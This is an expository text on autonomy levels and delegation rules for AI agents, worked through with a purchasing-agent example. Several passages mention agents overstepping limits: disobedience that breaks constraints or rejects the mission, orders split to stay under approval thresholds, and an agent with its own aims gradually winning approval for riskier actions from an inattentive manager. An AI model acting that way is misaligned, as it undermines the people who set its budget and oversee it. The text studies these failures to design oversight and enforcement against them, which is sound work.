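Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "weak delegation" for cases where one party relies on something another will do anyway. Suppose a firm plans its stock around a supplier's regular Tuesday delivery run without telling the supplier. If the supplier moves the run to Thursday, the firm has a problem, but the supplier hasn't broken a promise.

Strict delegation rests on an agreement. The firm asks, the agent accepts, and both then share a list of ten beliefs. One of these is that the agent is "socially committed" to the firm to carry out the task. Strict delegation is therefore impossible without a commitment, in which the agent is the debtor and the firm the creditor. In the notation used earlier, a closed delegation and an open one differ only in how much the consequent specifies:

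- Closed: C(Agent, Firm, *true*, *100 parts are on order from Supplier A for 1,000 euros*)
- Open: C(Agent, Firm, *true*, *100 suitable parts are on order*)

Delegating a task also commits the firm. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a delegation entitles an agent to pursue a task if both sides know that the client is committed not to oppose it. A manager who tells the agent to choose a supplier and then cancels the order because they dislike the choice has broken that commitment.

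Singh objects that agents on a network can't generally establish mutual beliefs by exchanging messages. The objection applies to the other nine items on the list too, but the firm can drop the mutual-belief requirement and keep the two commitments. The scheme is therefore a useful basis for writing down what an agent at a given autonomy level owes, which the next section covers.

### From carrying out plans to making rules

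Falcone and Castelfranchi also rank autonomy by the kind of decision an agent makes. Here they use "executive" more narrowly than Castelfranchi did earlier, excluding planning. Van der Vecht, Dignum and colleagues (2008), in *A Dynamic Coordination Mechanism Using Adjustable Autonomy*, list the three original levels and a fourth, norm autonomy, which they credit to Verhagen.

| Level | What the agent decides | In the purchasing example |
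|---|---|---|
| Executive autonomy | How to carry out a given plan | Sends the order that the manager specified |
| Planning autonomy | How to reach a given goal | Chooses a supplier and terms for 100 parts |
| Goal autonomy | What to aim for | Decides that the firm should hold more stock |
| Norm autonomy | Which rules the organisation follows | Requires the firm's other agents to get two quotes |

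Norm autonomy filled a gap in discussions of autonomy levels, which largely ignored norms, according to a contribution to AAAI's *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, the 1999 symposium where Falcone and Castelfranchi presented their scheme. The contribution also argued that norms can increase an agent's autonomy because they make other agents more predictable. In the purchasing example, if every seller on the marketplace has to report delays, the agent can plan around late deliveries by itself. Without that norm, it might have to ask its manager what to assume each time it heard nothing from a supplier.

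The four levels of autonomy may not always build on one another in the order the table shows. An agent that drafts a marketplace's rules would have norm autonomy, but the marketplace's owner could still have set the agent's goal, such as reducing disputes. The agent would then have the highest level without the one below it. Similarly, a purchasing agent that can edit the register of approved suppliers has some power over the firm's rules, even if it otherwise only carries out orders.

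Van der Vecht and colleagues prefer to define autonomy by how far other agents influence a decision. Their definition covers influence on beliefs as well as on goals and plans, since an agent that lets others determine its beliefs can hardly be autonomous. In a simulation, they compared obedient firefighting agents, which went where a coordinator sent them, with independent ones, which acted only on what they could see. The table shows how many time steps four agents took to put out every fire.

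| Scenario | Obedient | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fires spread evenly | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Coordinator sees only half the area | 66.6 | 36.8 |
| Fires bunched together | 69.8 | 93.8 |

The independent agents did better when the coordinator was missing information and worse when some of them could see no fire and stood idle. The researchers used the first scenario as a baseline to check that both kinds of agent could do the job, and designed the other two to expose weaknesses, so the size of the gaps means little. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a higher level of autonomy is better. A manager who knows that another department has 300 spare parts should overrule the purchasing agent, while the agent should choose between suppliers whose stock changes by the hour. *Adjustable Autonomy*, van der Vecht's 2009 thesis, defines an agent as autonomous if it controls which outside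 influences it accepts. By that definition, an agent that obeys because it judges the coordinator to be better informed is still autonomous.

### Scales based on the person's role

Most well-known scales focus on the person instead. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the classic one in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea machines. Its familiar shortened form, applied to buying parts, looks like this.

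| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the manager does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every possible supplier |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Orders from that supplier if the manager approves |
| 6 | Orders unless the manager objects within a set time |
| 7 | Orders, then always informs the manager |
| 8 | Orders, and informs the manager if asked |
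| 9 | Orders, and informs the manager only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the manager |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is still useful, because it determines what happens when the manager is on holiday. The distinctions between the upper levels are less useful, because an agent that moves from level 7 to level 9 may buy the same things, and only its duty to report changes.

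*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale intended for language-model agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The manager runs the purchase, and the agent looks up prices when asked |
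| L2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the manager can take over any of the agent's tasks |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the purchase but asks for the manager's preferences along the way |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent for an important step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the manager can only read its logs or switch it off |

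L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the manager in both. An L3 agent would ask what faster delivery is worth to the firm, while an L4 agent would choose Supplier B and ask the manager to confirm. The L4 agent saves time, but Feng and colleagues worry that users who only approve things will stop reading what they approve. They see few uses for L5, since small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. The exceptions include sealed test environments and tasks so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

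The user can also be another agent. If the purchasing agent sends a helper to search for suppliers, the purchasing agent is the helper's user. The helper might work at L5 for the purchasing agent while the purchasing agent works at L4 for the manager.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with a bank account, a browser and an order system has far more agency, even if it asks before every step. A firm can limit either one, so it could remove the agent's access to the bank account instead of lowering its level of autonomy.

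*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving vehicles. It focuses mainly on when an agent should refuse or override an instruction, and this disobedience takes a different form at each level.

| Level | What the agent does | What disobedience would be |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Follows a fixed sequence | Impossible, though a misread instruction may look like it |
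| L1, support | Makes suggestions for a person to accept | Helping without being asked |
| L2, occasional autonomy | Handles well-defined parts of a task alone | Ignoring an instruction |
| L3, limited autonomy | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over to a person | Taking control from the person for a while |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Works alone all the time, though a person can override it | Breaking a constraint |
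| L5, full autonomy | Works alone in all conditions | Rejecting its mission |

A guide dog disobeys at L2 when it refuses to cross in front of a car, and at L3 when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. Mirsky wants artificial agents to make similar judgements. An agent would work out the person's immediate aim and their plan for reaching it, compare that plan with its own standing goals, and, if they conflict, suggest an alternative or refuse.

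Refusal is the useful kind of disobedience for a purchasing agent. If a manager tells the agent to pay an invoice and the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, holding the payment and asking for confirmation may save the firm 1,000 euros. If the new details are genuine, the payment is a little late. Disobedience at L4 is much riskier. Mirsky's example is a warehouse robot that breaks through a fence to remove explosives from a fire. A purchasing agent with the same freedom could exceed its budget whenever somebody convinced it that there was an emergency. The firm can let its agent refuse instructions without letting it break constraints such as the budget.

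### One agent on three scales

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses among approved suppliers and orders within its budget, but asks the manager before using a new supplier. The table shows where this agent and two variations of it fall on three of these scales.

| Version of the agent | Level by kind of decision | Feng and colleagues | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only about new suppliers | Planning, second of four | L4, approver | L3, limited autonomy |
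| Asks the manager to approve every order | Planning, second of four | L4, approver | L1, support |
| Repeats the same order every month and asks nobody | Executive, lowest of four | Close to L5, observer | L0, no autonomy |

Some of these placements are debatable, but the differences between the scales are too large to be a matter of detail. When the manager starts approving every order, the agent drops two levels on Mirsky's scale but stays at the same level on the others, because it still makes the plan and the manager still acts as an approver, although for more orders.

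The monthly order is the most extreme case. It needs no one's involvement, so, like the unsupervised calculator, it has high autonomy by the definition of Feng and colleagues. But the program decides nothing, so it is at the bottom of the other two scales. If the firm tells a supplier that its agent is "at level 4", the supplier learns very little unless it also knows the scale.

### Objections to a single ladder

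Many researchers think that no single ladder can work, partly because autonomy has several dimensions. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, it increases as the task becomes more open, the client does less of the checking, and the agent makes more decisions. One agent is clearly more autonomous than another only if it has at least as much freedom in every respect and more in at least one. For example, one agent might choose suppliers but have the warehouse check its deliveries, while another must use a named supplier but checks deliveries itself. Neither is clearly more autonomous, so ranking one above the other requires an arbitrary choice about which freedom counts for more. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy itself as one of five dimensions of being an agent, alongside learning, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and consistency over time.

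A firm could give an agent a short profile instead of one number, recording separately who chooses suppliers, who approves orders and who checks deliveries. A three-line profile is less convenient than a single number, but still easy for a manager to read.

A level also depends on the task. The US Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense abandon its efforts to define levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes its reasons. The board argued that people often misread Sheridan's levels as if a vehicle operated at one level throughout a mission, when a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each can divide the work between person and machine differently. Mirsky's guide dog similarly moves between L2 and L3 during a walk.

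This objection is strong against labelling a whole agent but much weaker against labelling a decision. "The agent is at level 7" is vague, but software can enforce "the agent is at level 7 for orders from approved suppliers and level 5 for new ones". The Board also objected mainly to using levels as a roadmap for developing new systems, which is different from a firm using them to grant permission.

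Roadmaps also imply that the highest level is the best. An article in Technology and Society criticizes the driving levels on which Mirsky builds for setting a direction without addressing whether the end point is desirable. Feng and colleagues avoid this implication by stressing that more autonomy doesn't make an agent better, though any numbered scale probably encourages it a little.

The most damaging confusion, at least for a firm, is between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do, which Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency and self-directedness. An agent is dangerous if it has more freedom than it can handle. If it has too little freedom, some of its ability is wasted, as happened with NASA's early Mars rovers. Engineers on Earth controlled them closely because a mistake would have been so serious, and the rovers never used their full abilities.

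Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, point out that Sheridan's levels describe the relationship between person and machine and take the machine's ability for granted. They propose measuring ability separately. The "behaviour potential" of a robot is the set of all courses that events can take when it runs its program within a time limit, and its "success potential" is the part of that set in which it reaches its goal. The robot's fulfilment is then

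fulfilment = size of success potential / size of behaviour potential.

If the firm simulates 200 different purchases and the agent gets the right parts on time and within budget in 170 of them, its estimated fulfilment is 170/200 = 0.85. A thermostat that only has to keep a room from getting too warm can score 1, given a strong enough air conditioner. The measure is useful for comparing agents on the same task, but the thermostat's higher score doesn't show that it is more capable than the purchasing agent. The score also isn't enough to decide how much freedom an agent should have, since the 30 failures might be late deliveries or payments to a fraudster.

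Feng and colleagues agree that autonomy and ability are separate, but their proposed test mixes them. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on the involvement it needed. An agent designed to consult its user could pass the first round and be rated L5 if it carries on when nobody answers. The test is therefore better at finding the least supervision an agent needs than at establishing how much its developer intended. Feng and colleagues also note that a level is a poor guide to risk. An L4 agent that can do something harmful as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as dangerous as an L5 agent that needs no click.

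Finally, levels describe how to divide work between people and machines but not how they should work together. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues propose designing around the ways people and machines depend on each other. For example, a purchasing agent could choose excellent suppliers and still disrupt the warehouse by not telling it when to expect the parts. No scale in this section would show this problem, but the firm can keep its levels and add a commitment to notify the warehouse.

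### Which scale to use

The firm should start from Falcone and Castelfranchi's questions about delegation when it writes down what the agent may decide. Answering them takes longer than picking a number, but the answers translate directly into policies and commitments. The firm can use the four levels from executive to norm autonomy to check quickly that it hasn't missed anything important, such as the power to edit the supplier register.

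The roles of Feng and colleagues are better for telling people what the firm expects of them. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which users of AI agents were unsure of their own role and some misunderstood when they had to take over. A manager who is told "you are the approver for new suppliers" knows what to do. Proposals to certify an agent's maximum level for outsiders, described in the next section, are also based on these roles. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 to 7 are more precise for individual approvals, because they distinguish between asking first, waiting for an objection and reporting afterwards.

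Mirsky's scale is most useful for deciding what the agent should do with a bad instruction, and fulfilment is most useful for comparing two agents before the firm buys one. The firm shouldn't use either to decide how much the agent may spend.

For the order of 100 parts, the result could fit in a few lines. The agent chooses among approved suppliers and orders within the monthly budget, then informs the manager. It asks before using a new supplier. The warehouse checks the delivery. The agent may refuse to make a suspicious payment but may never exceed the budget.

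## Setting an autonomy level and writing the commitments that define it

The firm has decided that its agent may choose among approved suppliers and order within the monthly budget, then inform the manager. This is still too loose to enforce. It sets no deadline for informing the manager, so an agent that reports an order three weeks later has complied. The firm also has not specified how long the agent should wait for an answer about a new supplier, or what happens to open orders if the manager takes over.

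The remedy is to define a level by permissions, prohibitions and commitments. The commitments are duties such as asking in certain cases, reporting by a deadline, staying within a limit and handing back control on request. Software can check whether an agent follows most rules like these, but not whether it is behaving "at level 3".

No single author seems to have proposed all of this. In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi included a commitment in every strict delegation, but they didn't list duties for each level. The earliest explicit statement of the broader idea appears to be in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004). They wanted an agent's autonomy to be "bounded by explicit enforceable policy", and their policies included both permissions and duties. They didn't use numbered levels, and doubted that "more" and "less"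 autonomy fit on a single scale.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, links contracts to autonomy levels. It defines each level by the tools an agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to change something, and the checks it can't bypass. An "operational assurance contract" for each level adds the evidence the agent must provide, its budgets, its duty to undo failed changes and the records it must keep. The survey also separates drafting a change from applying it. A purchasing agent could likewise write a complete order without being able to send it.

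### KAoS: policies that change while an agent runs

Bradshaw's group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida built KAoS, a set of software services for managing policies on agents. Jung and colleagues describe an agent's situation by what it can do, may do and must do. Once the agent has met its obligations, it can choose any action that is both possible and permitted. An administrator adjusts the agent's autonomy with four types of policy.

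| Policy | Effect | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorisation | Permits an action | The agent may order from approved suppliers |
| Negative authorisation | Forbids an action | The agent may not pay in advance |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action after a trigger | The agent must report each order |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | The agent need not report orders below 50 euros |

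Raising an agent's autonomy level often means waiving one of its obligations, which is easy to overlook. Obligations also use the agent's resources, so an agent that has to write a long report on every order can do less of its other work.

KAoS works from outside the agent, so an administrator can add or remove a policy without rewriting the agent's code or relying on the agent to cooperate. If the firm runs short of cash on Tuesday, it can require approval for every order that afternoon and lift the requirement on Friday. Adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds, even on 2004 computers.

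Quick changes can create conflicts. Suppose one policy lets the agent order from every approved supplier, and a new one forbids orders from Supplier B, which is approved. KAoS detects the overlap and gives precedence to one policy, based on priority numbers and dates. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, it prompts the administrator, who can delete a policy, change the priorities or have the software rewrite the first policy as "every approved supplier except B".

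Policies can combine badly even when they don't conflict. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one policy stops agents from communicating inside their group and another stops them from communicating outside it, so the agents can't communicate at all. A firm could make the same mistake by forbidding orders on the marketplace in one policy and orders off it in another. KAoS could not yet flag such cases.

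An agent can also query KAoS before it acts to check whether an action is permitted, what duties would follow and what it would have to change to comply. For example, a query could show a purchasing agent that it still needs the manager's approval to try a new supplier.

Deciding when to adjust the policies is harder. Jung and colleagues argued that an agent should not be permitted to do more than it can probably achieve, but their method for deciding when and what to change was unfinished. They measured how fast KAoS processed policies but did not test whether adjusting autonomy improved anyone's work.

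### Norms for groups of people and agents

In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) defines autonomy as "freedom to select a course of action" and uses norms to vary it within mixed groups of people and software agents. A group norm sets a goal that the members must reach together and leaves the method to them. Members can then add norms about how to reach it, each with a sanction, and every added norm reduces someone's options.

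Suppose the firm obliges its purchasing agent, its accountant and its warehouse manager to have 100 parts on the shelf by day 12. With only this norm, the three decide among themselves who does what. Adding a norm that the agent must get the accountant's consent before ordering reduces the agent's autonomy and increases the accountant's. The firm could also split the group norm into individual ones. The accountant would have to release the money by day 1, the agent to order by day 2 and the warehouse manager to check the delivery by day 12. If all three comply, the group has met its obligation. In Dybalova's scheme, one of these parts can itself be a group norm that splits further.

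The software agents in this scheme decide whether to obey each norm by considering its priority and sanction. A norm therefore restricts an agent only if the sanction influences the agent's decision, so the firm should still protect its budget by blocking orders.

Dybalova tested the scheme in two studies in which mixed teams played Colored Trails, a computer game used to study cooperation. People coordinated some games and software agents coordinated others. Dybalova concluded that norms can coordinate such teams and vary their members' autonomy with the context. The studies are reasonable evidence that the mechanism works in a simple setting, but weaker evidence about disaster response, the application that inspired the work, which is far more uncertain and changes faster than a game. The agents also ran programs in a language designed for reasoning about norms, so language-model agents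 might respond to the same norms differently.

### Capability as a ceiling

Neither scheme gives a firm a procedure for choosing a level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, offer one, based on the rules that the oil company ExxonMobil uses to review its AI projects. They start from the same distinction that Bradshaw and colleagues drew between what an agent can do and what it may do, and give each its own scale. The procedure has four steps:

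1. Rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5. A C1 agent is a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, a C3 agent can complete a task that a person defines, and a C5 agent can run an entire operation.
2. Take the matching level of allowed autonomy as a ceiling. A C4 agent may operate at A4 at most.
3. Assess the risk at that level. If it is unacceptable, go down one level and assess it again.
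4. Stop at the first level with an acceptable risk. If even A1 is too risky, redesign the system before using it.

| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carries out the work, calling the agent when needed | One small task at a time | Looks up a price |
| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and acts on them | Gives advice | Recommends Supplier A |
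| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carries out several steps, with approval, a way to undo them or another safeguard | Places an order that the manager approved or can cancel |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Acts without approval for each step, sometimes irreversibly | Keeps parts in stock within a budget |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Runs an operation under delegated authority | Runs all of the firm's purchasing |

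Zheng and colleagues applied this procedure to a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes the work to specialised agents. One looks for gaps, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a repair job then fills in the missing data. Rated separately, each specialised agent is only at C3, but together they can plan and complete work toward a broad goal, so the researchers rated the whole system C4.

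The company nevertheless runs the system at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, or waste a lot of computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The company considered A3 safe enough because it could check the repaired data against a reliable source and undo the repairs, and because each specialised agent reasons through only three or four steps at a time. It could also have chosen A2, in which the system would suggest repairs for people to carry out.

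A second system, which helps engineers review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year, is at C3 but may only give advice. Nobody can easily check its conclusions against an outside source, and a firm can't undo a poor choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The purchasing firm can use the difference between the two cases as a guide. It can check an order against the price list and cancel standard parts the same day, but it may have to pay for custom parts as soon as the supplier starts cutting steel. Standard orders can therefore have a higher autonomy level than custom ones.

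The procedure has some weaknesses. Most of the judgement is in step 3, which relies on the company's existing risk questionnaire, so another firm could follow the same steps and choose a different level. The ceiling also seems wrong for very simple programs. A script that repeats the same order every month can't reason, so it would be at C1 and could act only when someone calls it. But it is fairly safe to leave alone because it can't do anything else. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with a limit set by capability.

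A more practical problem is that A3 covers several arrangements. One A3 purchasing agent might need approval for every order, while another orders freely and gives the manager an hour to cancel. The manager and the agent need to know which applies, and they can't tell from the level alone. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how consistently different reviewers assign the levels.

### Levels as one part of a wider authorisation

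*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses five levels for a share-trading agent and presents them as specific to trading. They look similar to ExxonMobil's levels, but the labels don't match.

| Trading level | What the agent may do | Nearest ExxonMobil level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only | None |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and draft proposals | A2 |
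| A2 | Act after a person or an equivalent outside check approves | A3 |
| A3 | Act alone within set limits | A4, or A3 if someone can undo the action |
| A4 | Act alone and delegate to other agents within set limits | None |

An agent at A2 can spend money under one scheme but only give advice under the other, so a firm that copies a level from elsewhere should also copy its definition.

The bigger difference is that Shajari's level is only one of eleven parts of an agent's authority. The others include the actions it may take, the accounts it may use, limits on value, the right to delegate, the approvals it needs, its obligations and its period of validity. In a sample profile, a portfolio-managing agent has a maximum level of A3 and may trade three named shares. It may place orders up to $30,000, but needs a person's approval above $20,000. It may never withdraw cash or change the risk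 policy.

The agent's principal declares these permissions and limits as a maximum. The same file contains separate policy rules that reduce the agent's authority when conditions change, for example by ruling out orders while the market is halted. The system can't raise the agent's authority above the declared maximum. Zheng and colleagues base the upper limit on what the agent is able to do, while Shajari bases it on what the principal is willing to permit. A firm needs both limits and should apply the lower one.

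Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated stockbroker. The prototype rejected actions outside the agent's authority and reduced that authority when market conditions changed. Because Shajari designed the system and the tests together, the results show that the software follows its rules but don't show whether those rules are good for trading or would suit purchasing.

### Certificates for outsiders

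The firm's suppliers may also want to know how closely anyone supervises the agent that places its orders. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to tell them. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and working environment. Other agents and their developers could read it before dealing with the agent.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed, though a small change might need only a quick review.

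A certificate could help a supplier predict how a negotiation will go. If both sides' agents have to consult a person at every step, the deal will be slow, and the supplier might prefer to telephone. But the certificate would use the levels based on the user's role, which don't include a spending limit. A supplier mainly needs to know whether the agent has authority to bind the firm to a 1,000-euro order, and can't learn that from an L4 certificate. The firm could tell suppliers this by publishing a few terms of its own, such as the largest order its agent may place without approval.

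Renewing an agent's certificate could be a burden, because developers often change models and tools. It is also hard to prove that an agent will never exceed its certified autonomy level, since tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. A supplier would be wise to treat a certificate as evidence of the agent's usual behaviour.

### Four levels for the purchasing agent

The purchasing firm can combine these ideas in one table. Each column is a level, and each row is a term that software or a person can check.

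| Term | Level 1: advises | Level 2: orders with approval | Level 3: orders within limits | Level 4: orders and delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without approval, in any 7 days | None | None | 2,000 euros per supplier, 4,000 in total | 5,000 euros per supplier, 8,000 in total |
| Approvals | The manager places every order | Every order | New suppliers, contracts over 3 months, anything above the limits | New suppliers, contracts over a year, anything above the limits |
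| Reporting | Reasons for each recommendation | Full terms with each request | Each order by the end of the day | The same, with the name of the helper that placed it |
| Subcontracting | None | Helpers that search but can't order | Helpers that search but can't order | Helpers that order within the agent's own limits and can't delegate further |
| What the manager owes | A decision within 2 working days | An answer within 4 working hours, from the manager or a deputy | The same, and a check of five random orders a week | The same, and a spending limit for each helper before its first order |

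Some terms apply at every level. The agent's orders may not total more than 10,000 euros in any 30 days, including orders the firm hasn't paid for yet. The agent may not edit the register of approved suppliers. If it finds that the firm can't make a payment on time, it must tell the manager at least 2 working days before the deadline, or at once if less time remains. When the manager tells it to stop, it must place no more orders and must, within 10 minutes, send a list of open orders and payments.

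For the order of 100 parts for a total of 1,000 euros, a level 1 agent recommends the supplier and the manager places the order. At level 2, the agent asks at 10:00 and should have an answer by 14:00. At level 3, it orders immediately and reports by the end of the day. But if it had already spent 1,500 euros with the same supplier that week, the new order would bring the total to 2,500 euros, so it would have to ask. At level 4, a helper could place the order, which would still count toward the agent's limits.

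The manager's deadlines matter as much as the agent's. In the running example, the supplier's offer stays open for one day. A manager at level 1 who takes the full two days will lose the offer without breaking any rule, so the firm should shorten that deadline for offers that expire sooner. Four working hours is usually short enough, unless the agent asks late in the afternoon.

In the notation for commitments, the main duties at level 3 look like this:

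- C(Agent, Firm, *the agent places an order*, *the manager has a report by the end of the day*)
- C(Agent, Firm, *the manager says stop*, *the manager has a list of open orders and payments within 10 minutes*)
- C(Manager, Production department, *the agent asks for approval*, *the agent has an answer within 4 working hours*)

The creditor of the manager's commitment is the production department, because it needs the parts and suffers if the answer is late. The agent has no stake in the answer and would be a poor judge of whether to excuse the manager. The firm also has to specify what happens if the manager doesn't answer. The safer rule is that the agent may not order without an answer, and that an unanswered request goes to the manager's deputy after 4 hours.

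Different terms need different kinds of enforcement. A runtime gate can block orders that exceed the limits or lack approval. It can't make the agent write a report, but the firm can compare the order system's records with the reports each evening. When the firm tells the agent to stop, it should also cut off the agent's access to the order system, so that stopping doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel what it has already agreed to. The agent has to hand over the list because the firm will still owe the supplier 1,000 euros if the 100 parts arrive and it accepts them.

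### How a badly written level fails

Suppose the firm had written "ask before any important purchase". The agent might reasonably ask about 1,000 euros' worth of parts but not about a software subscription at 60 euros a month. Over two years, though, the subscription would cost 1,440 euros, and it may be much harder to cancel. Feng and colleagues list it as an open problem that agents meant to ask only before consequential actions may not reliably recognise which actions those are. The firm can avoid much of the problem by naming facts that software can read, such as the contract's total cost and length and the supplier's status. It can still add "ask if in doubt", but shouldn't rely on it.

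Limits on single orders are easy to get around. If the agent needs approval only for orders above 2,000 euros, it can buy 9,000 euros' worth of steel in five orders of 1,800. It may do this without being dishonest, because it finds that small orders go through faster. Shajari's sample profile has this flaw, since one order for 30,000 dollars needs approval but two orders for 15,000 do not. Other limits in the profile do cap how much of the portfolio a single share can make up.

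A total over several days is better, but the details matter:

- A limit per supplier isn't enough. With five suppliers, the agent could spend 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 euros in a day, so level 3 also has an overall limit.
- A limit per calendar month lets the agent spend 10,000 euros on 31 March and another 10,000 on 1 April. Counting any 30 days in a row prevents this.
- A limit on payments acts too late. Payment for the parts may not fall due until day 15, and by then the agent could have ordered far more than the firm can afford. The limit should count orders from the moment the agent places them.
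- As with any shared budget, each helper's orders have to count toward the agent's total.

Shajari's scheme can also limit the number of orders in a given period. This would stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop and places hundreds of tiny orders, but it does little against one that splits a purchase into a few large pieces.

Approvals fail when the manager stops reading the requests. If a level 2 agent sends 60 requests a day and each takes 3 minutes to review, the manager needs 3 hours. A manager with only half an hour can spend 30 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to compare suppliers. The promise to answer within 4 hours can make this worse, because the quickest way to keep it is to approve everything. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent with aims of its own could take advantage of an inattentive user and gradually get approval for riskier actions.

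Moving the agent to level 3 could therefore improve the manager's oversight. If only 6 of the 60 orders exceed the limits or involve a new supplier, the manager can spend 5 minutes on each in the same half hour. The firm can also check whether the manager is paying attention by occasionally sending a test request with an obvious mistake, such as 1,000 parts instead of 100. The order system should block the test order even if the manager approves it.

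Even a careful approval can become outdated. Shajari cites an example from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. A procurement agent gets authorisation for a purchase, and the user then lowers the spending limit. The agent completes the purchase anyway, because its old authorisation still works. In Shajari's design, the system gives the agent's authority a new version number whenever that authority changes. Each authorisation carries the version number that was current when the system issued it, and the gate rejects any authorisation with an old number. The agent can then ask again under the new terms.

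The purchasing firm can get most of the benefit with a rule that approvals lapse after 24 hours or when the level's terms change, whichever comes first. The gate should check that the approval is still valid just before the order leaves the firm. This leaves a small gap, because the firm could lower the limit while the order is on its way to the supplier. The supplier's system would have to check the approval too to close that gap.

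## Raising and lowering the level

Suppose the purchasing agent has worked at level 2 for three months, and the manager is tired of approving every order. The firm needs rules for when the agent may move to level 3, who decides, and what would return it to level 2. Several researchers proposed such rules in 2026, most of which make it harder to raise a level than to lower one. That makes sense, because an agent promoted too early can spend 4,000 euros a week on the wrong things, which is worse than wasting some of the manager's time by keeping it at level 2 too long.

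### Promotion one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The purchasing agent could order standard parts alone while the manager still approves every price it negotiates. The agent starts each skill by only observing. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in isolation, later produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally works alone under monitoring.

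The move from observing to drafting requires only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. For later moves, software divides the agent's outputs into consecutive windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate *ρ*, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up if and only if

*ρ*(latest window) < *ρ*(three windows earlier), *ρ*(latest window) ≤ *τ*, *Q* = 1 and *H* = 1.

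*τ* is the highest acceptable correction rate. *Q* is 1 if enough of the latest outputs reach a minimum quality score, or if the firm has no reliable way to score them. *H* is 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation.

Suppose each window contains 50 orders, *τ* is 5%, and the firm has no quality score. The manager corrects 6 orders in the first window, then 4, 3 and 2, so the correction rate falls from 12% to 4%. The agent now meets the first two conditions and needs only the authorisation.

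Under the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections in any window could never move up, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. The firm should require only that the correction rate has not risen.

The system automatically lowers a skill's level if the correction rate goes above a second threshold, or if the agent's work becomes too unlike what it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary variation doesn't keep moving the agent up and down. If the firm demotes the agent for 6 or more corrections in 50 orders, an agent with a steady 4% correction rate has about a 1.4% chance of demotion in each window of 50 orders. If its rate rises to 20%, the chance is about 95%. A single payment to a fraudster should be enough for demotion.

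The correction rate becomes less informative once the agent works alone, because people can't correct mistakes they don't see. The firm therefore has to keep checking a random sample of orders. The rate can also rise without the agent getting worse. For example, if the firm starts to prefer suppliers with lower emissions, the manager will correct more orders until someone updates the agent's instructions.

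Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model scored another's answers. The average score was 0.930 when requests moved to a new topic, and it rose to 0.957 after the system switched to a different way of producing answers. The pilot tested answer quality but not the rules for promotion and demotion.

### Proof that the work is finished

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, sets requirements for each, and bases promotion on evidence that doesn't depend on a person noticing mistakes. For example, an agent may hand back work without approval at every step only once each piece of work it reports as finished has passed an independent check or carries a warning that it hasn't. It may run other agents only once independent checks support at least 95% of its claims to have finished something.

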